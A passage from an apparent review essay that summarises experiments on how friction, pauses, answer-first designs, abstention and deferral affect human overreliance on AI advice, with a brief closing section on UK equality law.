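The experiment cannot show whether the group with the label needed the extra time, because no group saw the label while working at a constant pace. On cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, selective time without a label raised accuracy by about one point over constant time, and adding the label raised it by another six. The label alone might have raised accuracy as much, or people might need both a reason for doubt and the time to act on it. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It matters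 to designers because a label takes almost no time to read, while extra time on unsure cases leaves less for confident ones.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. Participants answered science questions, saw an AI's answer with a percentage confidence, and could then change their own. After each question they rated their trust in the AI out of 10. In one group, whenever that rating was above 8, people had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's next answer before deciding. The wait reduced overreliance and improved accuracy compared with a group that saw the same confidence figures but never had to wait, so a pause can help even when people already see the AI's confidence.

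In that experiment, however, the pauses depended on the user's level of trust, not the AI's doubt. No group paused on every question, so the experiment does not show that well-timed pauses beat constant ones. Pauses based on trust would also be hard to build into a real tool, because the researchers' estimates of trust from behaviour alone were not accurate enough to identify the moments of high and low trust.

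### Less agreement where the AI was confident

Rastogi and colleagues expected people to go along with the AI when they had only 10 seconds for cases where it was confident. But the group with confidence-based time and no label agreed with it on 84% of those cases, compared with 88.1% under constant time and 87.9% under random time. When the AI was confident and right, this group followed it only 86% of the time.

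The researchers suspect that the pauses made the AI look worse than it was, because people had the most time to study its predictions when they were no better than chance and the least time when they were most reliable. Explaining the pauses with a label reduced the problem. The group with the label also had 10 seconds on confident cases, so hurry alone is a weak explanation. However, a label reading "high" would itself encourage agreement.

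People became more suspicious on the cases without extra time, which is the opposite of the spillover that designers usually fear. The suspicion did little good, because few of the AI's confident errors were easy to spot. People working without AI got only 29.8% of the cases where the AI was confidently wrong right. The percentages for the group without the label imply that it let through roughly four in five of these errors.

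### Anchoring or reasonable trust?

Rastogi and colleagues describe people's agreement with wrong predictions as a bias, and they define it with a formula. A person's odds on one outcome over the other are

> (odds from the facts)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

where the prior odds are what the person believed before seeing either. Someone who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents at 1. Anchoring on the AI means a β above 1, which gives its prediction more weight than its reliability deserves.

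Collins objects that people had good reason to give the prediction a lot of weight, because they had been told the AI was 85% accurate and had seen practice cases that bore this out. The researchers' own formula supports him. With β at 1 and even prior odds, an 85% accurate prediction gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 in its favor, so a rational person should overrule it only if the facts alone would make them more than 85% sure of the opposite answer. At the AI's true accuracy in the second experiment, 60%, being more than 60% sure would be enough. Someone who reasoned correctly from the false figure would therefore accept many wrong predictions, and researchers can't use the rate of agreement to tell that person from a biased one.

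Rastogi and colleagues defend the false figure as realistic because a model can perform worse in use than in development. That makes the experiment a reasonable study of misplaced trust. But as Collins (2026) replies in *The AI behind the curtain*, it is hard to study anchoring bias after deliberately giving people grounds for trust.

The second experiment fits his reading slightly better. If people were following a bad accuracy figure, better information should help them and extra time alone should not. The label showing which predictions to doubt was the only addition that made a clear difference. The first experiment fits either account, because a rational person who studies the facts for longer can also find enough evidence to overrule the AI.

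Collins also argues that people usually give AI advice too little weight, and that they would have done so here if the AI really had been 85% accurate. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That result doesn't show that people gave the advice too little weight, because a team can also do worse by following bad advice. But his hypothetical does show a limit of the time rule, because if the AI were right 85% of the time and people 62%, giving people longer to move away from its answer would do harm in most cases.

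People can still reason wrongly about an AI's reliability. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that people confuse a system's general accuracy with the chance that a particular suggestion is right, and so ignore the base rate. Suppose that 80% of students pass and that an AI correctly identifies 85% of those who pass and 85% of those who fail. When it predicts a failure, it is right only 59% of the time. Someone who gives that prediction an 85% chance of being right is mistaken, even though the AI's overall accuracy is 85%. Testing for this error would require comparing how people respond to predictions of passing and of failing, and the student-grades results do not include that comparison.

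### When people are already in a hurry

The time rule gives people more time on cases where the AI is unsure by giving them less on the rest, and rushing can make people rely more on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, an index of how far 28 participants moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

Time pressure can also change which kind of help works best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had 316 people solve logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. Some saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it. Half of each group worked with timers on the screen, including one that suggested a minute per puzzle. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

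| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| No timer, answer first | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Timer, advice first | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Timer, answer first | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Without a timer, the two kinds of help did not differ significantly on any measure. With a timer, seeing the advice first was much faster and led to more overreliance, while accuracy stayed about the same. Based on the averages, people under time pressure would earn credit for about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice first and about 17 when they had to answer first. Showing advice first is therefore better for clearing a queue, despite the greater overreliance, but the extra 14 seconds needed to answer first may be worthwhile if a single wrong medicine could kill someone.

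People can also keep hurrying after a time limit is lifted. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between timed and untimed five-minute shifts. After a timed shift, people kept working at much the same pace without the timer. Under the time rule, people who rush through cases where the AI is confident might also rush those where it is unsure. Rastogi and colleagues guarded against the effects of rapid switching by grouping cases into blocks of five with the same time limit. A real tool could group its queue the same way.

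The best use of extra time also seems to depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they overrelied on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavier overreliers' accuracy rose from 55% to 70% when they answered before seeing the AI's advice. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first.

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, the same team (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) tested a tailored policy on 526 people. They identified overreliers using two easy puzzles with deliberately wrong advice. Under the policy, overreliers then saw the AI's advice only when the AI was certain. They were 3 points more accurate than the AI, while overreliers who saw its advice on every puzzle were 3 points less accurate than it. Across all participants, however, the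 tailored policy was not significantly better than the alternatives.

Even the gain for overreliers depended on a perfect signal of when the AI was wrong. The researchers set the simulated AI to count as uncertain whenever its advice was wrong and as certain whenever it was right or second-best, so the policy withheld only the wrong medicines, and all of them. By contrast, the real model in the student-grades experiment was confident in 6 of its 16 errors.

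## Asking people to answer first only where they are likely to beat the AI

An AI's low confidence is not enough reason on its own to make a person think harder about a case. If the AI is 60% sure and the person would be right half the time, following the AI is still the better choice. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built a system that estimated the chance that a particular person would be right on a particular case. It asked for that person's own answer first only when this estimate was higher than the AI's confidence.

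### Estimating a person's chance of being right

Participants predicted whether a US adult earned more than $50,000 a year from that person's age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The researchers used participants' behaviour to estimate how likely they were to be right, rather than asking them, because people's stated confidence had no significant relationship with their accuracy in a small preliminary study.

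Each person first judged 20 profiles without AI. The system fitted a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to those answers and turned it into if-then rules, which the person could correct. For each new profile, the system then found the 10 most similar people in a data set with known incomes. It used the rules to predict what the participant would have answered about each of them, and checked those predicted answers against the true incomes. Closer matches counted for more:

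> chance of being right = average over the 10 matches of [w × (1 if the predicted answer is right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 ÷ (2 + distance)

The distance measures how much a match differs from the new profile. A match at distance 0 counts as 1 if the predicted answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At distance 2 it counts as 0.75 or 0.25, and a very distant match counts as about 0.5 either way, the same as chance.

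Ma and colleagues tried the method on 30 people. The rules correctly predicted 80.7% of the participants' answers on 20 further profiles. Without their corrections, the rules predicted 77.5%, which was not significantly lower, so a tool could probably skip asking for corrections.

A trigger should be judged by how often it correctly picks between the person and the AI when only one of them is right. The system did so in 76.4% of these cases, compared with 66.7% for a simpler rule that favoured the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%.

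### What the adaptive order achieved

The main experiment produced 289 valid responses. After the first 20 profiles, each participant judged 20 more under one of five designs. The AI was right on 14 of these 20 additional profiles.

| Design | What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Only the profile | 72.1% |
| Confidence display | The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates | The AI's answer, its chance of being right and the person's | 75.8% |
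| Adaptive order | A request to answer first if the person's chance was higher; otherwise the AI's answer at once | 76.7% |
| Adaptive hiding | Only the AI's explanation if the person's chance was higher; otherwise its answer too | 75.4% |

The adaptive order scored 4.7 points higher than the confidence display, a statistically significant difference equal to about one more right answer in 20. Given how much individual scores varied, the true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 8 points. The designs that showed both estimates or hid some answers also scored higher than the confidence display, but those differences were just short of statistically significant.

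Showing people both estimates worked almost as well as the adaptive order, without forcing them to do anything. Much of the gain may therefore come from better information about who is likely to be right. But the adaptive order has the advantage of not relying on people to believe a number. Of those who saw both estimates, 23% doubted them and 25% ignored them.

People working alone were right on about 80% of the profiles that the AI got right, which implies that they were right on about 54% of those it got wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have scored about 86%, so there was room to do better. A system that used the person's unaided answer where it rated the person more likely to be right, and the AI's answer elsewhere, would have scored about 79%. Using the 70% confidence rule to choose between the two answers would have scored about 76%.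 These figures are rough and combine two groups of participants, but they suggest that giving people the final say added nothing to what the trigger could have achieved by itself.

### Confident errors and hidden answers

Comparing the AI's confidence with the person's likely accuracy can catch errors that a low-confidence trigger must miss. If the AI is 80% sure of a wrong answer, its confidence may be too high to set off such a trigger, but the system will still ask for the person's answer first if it estimates that the person is more than 80% likely to be right. When the AI was wrong with confidence above 70%, people did significantly better with the adaptive order, or when they saw both estimates, than with the confidence display. The confidence display probably made things worse in these cases, because a high figure beside a wrong answer encourages people to accept it.

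However, only two of the 20 profiles were confident errors, and everyone judged the same 20. The result is therefore based on many people's judgments of the same two cases, and it might differ with other profiles.

The new trigger also misses some of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people did much worse if the system had rated the AI above them than if it had rated them higher. This was true of all three designs that used the estimates, and no design did significantly better than another on the missed errors.

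When the system rated the person as more likely to be right but the AI was right anyway, people who could not see the AI's answer did significantly worse than those who answered first or saw both estimates. Such cases are common because the AI can be less reliable than the person and still usually be right, for example if the person has an 80% chance of being right and the AI has a 60% chance. Hiding the AI's answer prevents people from using it as a second opinion, which they can still do if they answer first.

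The people who sometimes weren't shown the AI's answer also agreed with it least when the system rated it above them and showed its answer. Ma and colleagues suspect that these people got used to working without it. That would be a spillover towards relying on the AI too little, like the one Rastogi and colleagues saw when people had less time for the AI's confident predictions.

Hiding the AI's advice reduced agreement with its wrong answers, and the evidence for this effect was stronger than the evidence for the adaptive order. However, losses on right answers offset the benefit. This is consistent with rough figures from the meal experiment, which suggest that withholding advice is worthwhile only when the AI is more than about 55% likely to be wrong. In the income experiment, even the AI's low-confidence answers were wrong only 40% of the time.

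### No group answered first every time

Ma and colleagues did not include a group that had to answer first on all 20 profiles. The adaptive order beat designs that never required people to answer first, but always requiring it might have scored just as well, in which case estimating people's ability would have been unnecessary. A group that answered first on randomly chosen profiles would have shown whether the choice of profiles mattered.

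Participants' own accounts suggest that the order did affect their behavior. One reported paying closer attention when the AI held back its answer and more or less deferring to it otherwise. About half of those who used the adaptive order (53%) described thinking harder when they had to go first, while 46% noticed little influence. For the first group, having to go first seems to have signaled that a case needed more care. Deferring on the other cases saves effort and does little harm when the estimates of where people are likely to beat the AI are good, but when those estimates are bad, nobody is left to catch the AI's errors.

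The method is also hard to use in other settings. It needs every user to answer some cases unaided, and it needs a store of similar cases with known outcomes. If-then rules work better with five facts about a person than with an image or a page of text. The estimates in the experiment also stayed fixed, although people's skill changes as they work with an AI.

### Learning which kind of help to give

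Ma and colleagues chose their rule in advance. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) instead had a program learn the rule from records of how people behaved with different kinds of help. The program used reinforcement learning, a method for learning which actions bring the highest reward in each situation. "Offline" means that it learned from data already collected, without experimenting on current users.

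Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to become more flexible. The researchers described the problem to the program in three parts:

- **States** are the situations that the program can tell apart. Each combined the person's need for cognition (how much they enjoy demanding thought), their score on three initial questions, their record on the idea being tested, which of four ideas that was, and whether the AI was right. This gave 64 states.
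- **Actions** are the kinds of help it can give: nothing, an explanation without an answer, an answer with an explanation, or a button that reveals both.
- **Rewards** are what it tries to increase. The reward was (1 − λ) × (1 if the current answer is right) + λ × (1 if a later, unaided answer on the same idea is right). Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

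The data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions and received the four kinds of help more or less at random. When the goal was accuracy, the researchers set the program to ignore effects on later questions. Its score for each kind of help in each state was essentially the share of people who had answered correctly after getting that help. About 3,400 answers covered 256 combinations of state and help, an average of 13 each, so many of the scores must have been unreliable.

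When the AI was right, the policy learned for accuracy mostly showed the answer with an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the policy usually gave no help to people who enjoyed thinking, and gave the others either no help or a button they had to click to see the advice. Making people click to see advice was also one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Here, people who enjoyed thinking less clicked only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. For them, the button prevented overreliance mainly because they usually didn't see the advice.

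In a first test with 316 people, the accuracy policy led to significantly better decisions than showing an answer and explanation every time. Participants who enjoyed thinking reached 75% accuracy with this policy, compared with 59% for people without help and 71% for the AI alone. In a second test with 964 people, participants who got less enjoyment from thinking reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI.

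These gains depended on a simplification that the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They meant one part of the state to represent the AI's uncertainty, but they set it according to whether the AI was actually right. An account of the work from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes this input as the AI's confidence, which makes the system seem closer to practical use than it was. Each question had only two options, so a tool with this information could have been right every time by recommending the other option whenever the AI was wrong.

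The second test also compared the learned accuracy policy with mild blanket friction, in which one group saw only explanations throughout and had to work out the answers themselves. The accuracy policy did significantly better in both halves of the sample. It also beat a policy that chose among the four kinds of help at random, which is better evidence that matching the help to the case matters. Neither comparison isolates the value of selective forcing, because the accuracy policy relied heavily on withholding help and had exact information about when to do so.

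### Accuracy and learning call for different triggers

Learning was harder to improve. In the first test, people who got less enjoyment from thinking did better on later unaided questions after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy. But they did no better than people who had seen every answer with an explanation. In the second test, the researchers found no significant overall difference in learning between the policies.

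The learning policy's choices depended on the person but not on whether the AI was right. It showed explanations without answers more often to people who enjoyed thinking less than others did. The AI's correctness probably made no difference because the explanations stated true facts about exercise even when they supported the wrong choice. A tool meant to build skill may therefore need to withhold answers even in cases where the AI is perfectly reliable, which a trigger designed to catch errors would never select.

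Among people who enjoyed thinking less than others, those who saw only explanations learned significantly more than those who also saw answers. But they also accepted significantly more wrong advice, which cognitive forcing would not predict. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may have engaged with a misleading explanation and found it convincing. If so, making people think harder helps them catch errors only when what they see points to the mistake.

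### Pausing people when their trust is high

A tool can also trigger friction when people are likely to accept whatever they are told. Srinivasan and Thomason, whose 10-second pauses came up in the student-grades section, triggered it when participants rated their trust above 8 out of 10. Participants gave this rating after each of 30 questions, once they had learned the right answer.

When people's first answers differed from the AI's, their trust in the AI correlated strongly with how often they switched to its answer (0.80 to 0.95 in three versions of the experiment). In one of these versions, doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

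Under the designer's rule, high trust indicates how much friction might raise the catch rate, but not that the AI is wrong. People give a good AI high trust ratings, so a trigger based on trust will interrupt many who are about to accept a right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be harmless when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

They show the size of the pause's benefits only in a chart, but they give figures for a related intervention with the same trigger. People saw a counter-explanation, a few sentences on why the AI's answer might be wrong, instead of a pause. Showing it when trust was high cut overreliance by 10 to 23% and improved accuracy by 8 to 20%, depending on the version of the experiment.

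Delay alone did not always help. When trust was below 5, some people saw a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking before they saw its answer. The message was meant to make them take the answer more seriously, but it had little effect.

### Rare warnings against constant ones

The counter-explanation experiment comes closest to directly testing selective against blanket friction. Participants saw counter-explanations never, on every question, or only when their trust was above 8. Showing them on every question helped less than showing them selectively. When the AI was overconfident, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them.

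At those moments, the constant and selective groups saw the same kind of warning, so the difference must come from what happened earlier, from which people still trusted the AI, or from chance. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. That would be a strong argument for selective friction, because a warning would work better partly by being rare. But people who still rate their trust at 9 or 10 after many objections may also be unusually hard to persuade.

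The evidence is too limited to settle the question. The researchers tested whether showing counter-explanations selectively differed significantly from never showing them, but not whether it differed significantly from always showing them. The groups were also small, with 30 people in each for the science questions and 20 in each for the diagnoses. When the researchers averaged the results by person, most conditions had fewer than 10 people with enough moments of high or low trust to include.

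They found a similar pattern when they tried to reduce underreliance with explanations that supported the AI's answer. The explanations helped when shown only at moments of low trust, but showing them on every question made the doctors less accurate overall, perhaps because people saw more persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One group saw supporting arguments when their trust was low and opposing ones when it was high. When trust was high, their overreliance was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% for people who saw no arguments. Their accuracy when trust was either low or high was 67.8%, compared with 58.4%. This experiment had no group that saw arguments on every question.

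### Finding out whom to slow down

A tool that uses trust as a trigger has to measure it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction record, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's ratings. The F1 score for detecting high-trust moments was no higher than 0.5, which a method would get if it found half of those moments and half of its flags were wrong.

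Asking people to rate their trust in the AI may be more practical. People who did so after every question behaved much like people who did not, so asking for ratings seems to do little harm. But participants gave their ratings just after learning whether the AI had been right. In most work, that feedback comes late or never, and trust may then reflect how convincing an AI sounds more than how reliable it is.

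Planted errors offer a more direct measure. In the first of their two personalisation experiments, Swaroop and colleagues gave 147 people occasional puzzles with deliberately wrong advice. Responses to two of these puzzles predicted with 92% accuracy whether a person was in the half that relied most on wrong advice. Adding response times and personality traits did not improve the prediction. Easy puzzles worked better than hard ones, probably because even careful people follow wrong advice when a puzzle is hard. The 92% figure may be too high, since the planted errors also counted towards the overall rate they were used to predict.

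One measurement may not stay accurate for long. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, proposed a system that learns during use when each person should get AI support. Srinivasan and Thomason object that the system assumes people will keep responding the same way to a given kind of help, even though each experience with the AI changes their trust. Swaroop and colleagues found some support for this concern, in that people's use of the AI's advice depended on the kind of help they had seen earlier in the session.

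Another approach still applies friction to everyone but lets people end it by doing their own thinking. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) studies a writing tool whose AI features become available once the user has engaged with the task, and compares it with a version that imposes a similar delay regardless of what the user does. This comparison separates the value of thinking from the value of waiting, which the pause experiment could not do.

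*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field, counted nine works that learn their policy for intervening and six that use rules or thresholds. The rest use a single fixed intervention. A fair test of selective friction would apply the same friction to every case in one group, to randomly chosen cases in a second, and to cases chosen by the trigger in a third.

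## An extra click, or no AI answer, on selected questions

Ma and colleagues needed a model of each person's judgement to decide who should answer first. Collins and colleagues, the computer scientists whose definition of friction came up at the start, used a much simpler method, a short quiz, to decide who should have to click twice before seeing an AI's answer.

They gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on four topics. The first 20, five per topic, made up the quiz. On the other 40, people could click a button to see which option a language model had picked. For 47 people, one click was always enough. The other 53 had to click a second button on any topic where their quiz score beat the model's average. The second button came with the question "Do you really want to see the prediction?" and both scores, for example 3 out of 10 for the AI and 4 out of 10 for the person. (The formula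 printed in the paper has the inequality backwards, which would give friction to the people who did worse than the model.)

The model was OpenAI's old text-davinci-003. The researchers lowered its accuracy further on two topics so that friction would be common on some topics and rare on others. Each pair of figures in the table lists the one-click group first and the friction group second.

| Topic | AI's accuracy | People given friction, out of 53 | People's accuracy | AI accuracy that people guessed |
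|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40%, 46% | 53%, 45% |
| Elementary mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67%, 66% | 63%, 57% |
| High-school computer science | 60% | 12 | 55%, 58% | 58%, 53% |
| High-school biology | 90% | 0 | 67%, 67% | 60%, 55% |

The friction group asked for the AI's answer significantly less often on all four topics, and their accuracy did not change significantly on any. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that friction reduces overreliance, but they measured how often people looked at the AI's answer, not how often they accepted a wrong one. Some participants said they clicked out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had, and losing those clicks would not change anyone's score.

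### Fewer clicks in biology

Clicks also fell in biology, where nobody had to click twice. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who had read that the AI was worse than they were at mathematics may have assumed it was also bad at biology, or that the reminders of their own scores may have made them more confident in general. People's beliefs at the end of the study fit both explanations. The friction group's guesses of the AI's accuracy were 5 to 8 points lower than the other group's, depending on the topic, and their guesses of their own accuracy were 8 to 12 points higher. The margins of error are too wide to distinguish between the two explanations.

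The feedback may also have contributed. After each question, people learned whether they were right and, if they had looked at the AI's answer, whether it was right. People who looked less often had fewer chances to learn how good the AI was at biology.

The student-grades experiment also found less trust in the AI on cases without extra time. In the biology experiment, this spillover pushed people away from an AI that was much more accurate than they were. Copying all its answers would have scored about 90%, while both groups scored 67%. Since the friction group did no worse than the other, the clicks it gave up probably wouldn't have improved its score, though a study of this size could have missed a loss of a few points.

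The quiz was also a crude way to decide when to require a second click. Someone guessing at random has a 37% chance of getting at least two of five four-option questions right, which was enough to trigger a message saying they were better than the AI at mathematics. Because the second click always came with that message, the experiment cannot show whether the effort or the information deterred people. One participant called the message "a major factor". A group that saw the scores without having to click again would have helped separate the two effects, as would a group that had to click twice on every topic.

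### When the AI gives no answer

Abstention, where the tool withholds the AI's answer, is a stronger intervention than a second click. In the income experiment, hiding the AI's answer did about as much harm when the answer was right as it did good when the answer was wrong. The result also depends on what people are told about the missing answer.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI had been too unsure to classify any of the 80 images, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right exactly half the time. Each person saw 20 images with no information about the AI, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with its guess, and 20 with both.

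People were right 61.9% of the time with the note alone and 58.4% with no information. The reported averages imply about 59% with both the note and the guess, and between 56% and 57% with the guess alone. When people saw a wrong guess without the note, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Showing the AI's guess with a note of doubt is flagging, and showing only the note is abstention, so this is a fairly direct comparison of the two on the same images. Abstention came out about 3 points ahead. It had an advantage on these images because the hidden guesses contained no useful information on average. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for other data or other uses.

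They suspect that the note helped because people inferred that the image was hard and concentrated more, but they did not measure the time people took. People may also have relaxed on images without the note, since nobody had told them that the AI had deferred on all 80 images. That would make the note look more helpful than it was.

A tool that withholds only some of its answers can cause a different problem. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The cause could be any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which need different treatments. An AI scored the likelihood of each disease separately. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced every wrong score and a few right ones with the message "the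 model defers to you", and left the other scores visible. The table covers only the diseases whose scores the tool withheld or would have withheld.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a withheld score to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not. The visible scores may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had, so practice may help. But the two groups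 also differed in age and profession, and the researchers did not test the difference.

This weakens the meal experiment's estimate that withholding bad advice would work better than forcing people to think about it. The estimate assumed that people who get no answer do as well as people who never had an AI. Jabbour and colleagues used a nearly perfect trigger, based on the true diagnoses, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did on their own.

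### Advice that follows a silence

Abstention can also affect later cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. People chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their choice. Every decision had two good options, and the AI recommended only those. In one group, the AI gave no advice on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. In the other group, it always gave advice, and on two of those four decisions it recommended a particular good option even to people who had already chosen the other one. In both groups, the AI's advice on the last two decisions always favoured a good option that the person had not chosen.

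People who rated their own financial skill highly, about a quarter of the sample, accepted this later advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had left some earlier questions unanswered and 38.2% if it had answered them all. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% of the time if some questions had gone unanswered and 73.4% if none had. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the drop among the less confident group was not.

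The silences seem to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept advice, rather than making them more willing. When their first answer was wrong, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence (60.6% and 56.7%). Afterwards the rate was 67.2% in the group with silences and 41.4% in the other. These figures come from only 182 answers. The always-advised group had also just had an AI contradict some good choices, which could have irritated them, but Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept later advice.

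The researchers' preferred explanation for the increase in acceptance is that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Experts did report about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But the researchers calculate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase, so most of it remains unexplained.

In the quiz experiment, friction led people to use the AI less where it was most reliable, while in the finance experiment, the AI's silence on some questions led confident people to use it more. The framing may be part of the reason, since the second-click message told people that the AI was worse than they were, whereas the finance instructions said that it would give input when that was likely to be useful. The finance advice was never wrong, so accepting it more often could do no harm. If a real tool abstained whenever it was unsure,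 the same increase would mean that people also accepted more of its confident errors.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

A designer can also let the AI handle the cases where it is confident and have people review only the rest. In the Serengeti project, the AI would sort nearly all the images, leaving people about 1,000 a month to check instead of 109,000.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out when this pays. Suppose an AI gives a well-calibrated probability x that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Write V(x) for the share of such statements that people classify correctly when they see x. The AI should decide alone whenever

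> max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise. To measure V, the researchers had 1,501 people check 30 statements each against a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and people could look things up. When the AI was at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. But they did worse than the AI whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%.

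| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 67.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people seeing its probability | 75.1% |

The accuracy figures for people without AI and for the two mixed arrangements are predictions from V. A second experiment with new participants tested them, and every result was within 1.6 points of its prediction. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no significant difference, which makes sense because a probability near 50% tells them little.

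People put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance, and they looked things up less, as the expected value of control predicts. This loss of effort did little damage. People did worse than the AI on confident cases because they overruled it too often, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. Friction on the confident cases would therefore have restored effort without addressing the main cause of the errors, and it might have encouraged people to overrule the AI even more.

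When the AI labels statements automatically, nobody sees its confident errors, and in this experiment there were many. If people judge the uncertain statements without seeing the AI's probability and the AI labels the rest, the averages imply that the AI would be wrong on about 24% of the statements it labels false and 19% of those it labels true. People would judge roughly a third of all statements, and about half the remaining errors would be on statements that nobody reviewed. But having people review those statements would not have helped on average, because people were slightly less accurate on them than the AI, even when they could see its probability. Professional fact-checkers might do better.

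The case for human checks weakens as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated the best arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The new arrangement still sent a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit from human help by changing what people saw. Its AI checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and was right 87.7% of the time. Handing the AI's 280 least confident verdicts to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, because people were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences. The method also needed several raters per sentence, with their majority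 vote counted as the human answer.

When raters also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the sentences that people judged. When they also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. This fits the Serengeti result, where showing the AI's low-confidence guesses did more harm than good. When the AI's confidence is low, showing its evidence without its answer can help. But the evidence stopped helping once raters had improved with practice.

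### Who gets the extra scrutiny

All these arrangements treat uncertain cases differently from other cases, and uncertain cases are not spread evenly across people. A lender's model may be less sure about applicants from groups with short or patchy credit records, and a content filter may be less sure about posts from communities that rarely appear in its training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares two responses under UK law, abstention and the low-confidence flag described earlier, which the paper calls selective friction. The flag is milder than a forced wait or a written answer.

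Both requiring an extra click and withholding the AI's answer can disadvantage the affected groups. Applicants with uncertain predictions may wait longer and depend more on the judgement of an individual loan officer, who may be prejudiced. With an extra click, the officer may also treat the uncertainty as a mark against the applicant.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two kinds of discrimination that matter here. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and it cannot be justified, with narrow exceptions. A confidence threshold mentions no such characteristic, so a claimant would have to show that low confidence was a very close stand-in for one. Indirect discrimination, which is easier to establish, arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of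 achieving a legitimate aim.

More accurate lending is a legitimate aim, but a rule is not proportionate if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same aim. The paper prefers friction to abstention for this reason. It argues that abstention is likely to fail the test because friction keeps the model's information visible and may serve the aim with less harm to protected groups.

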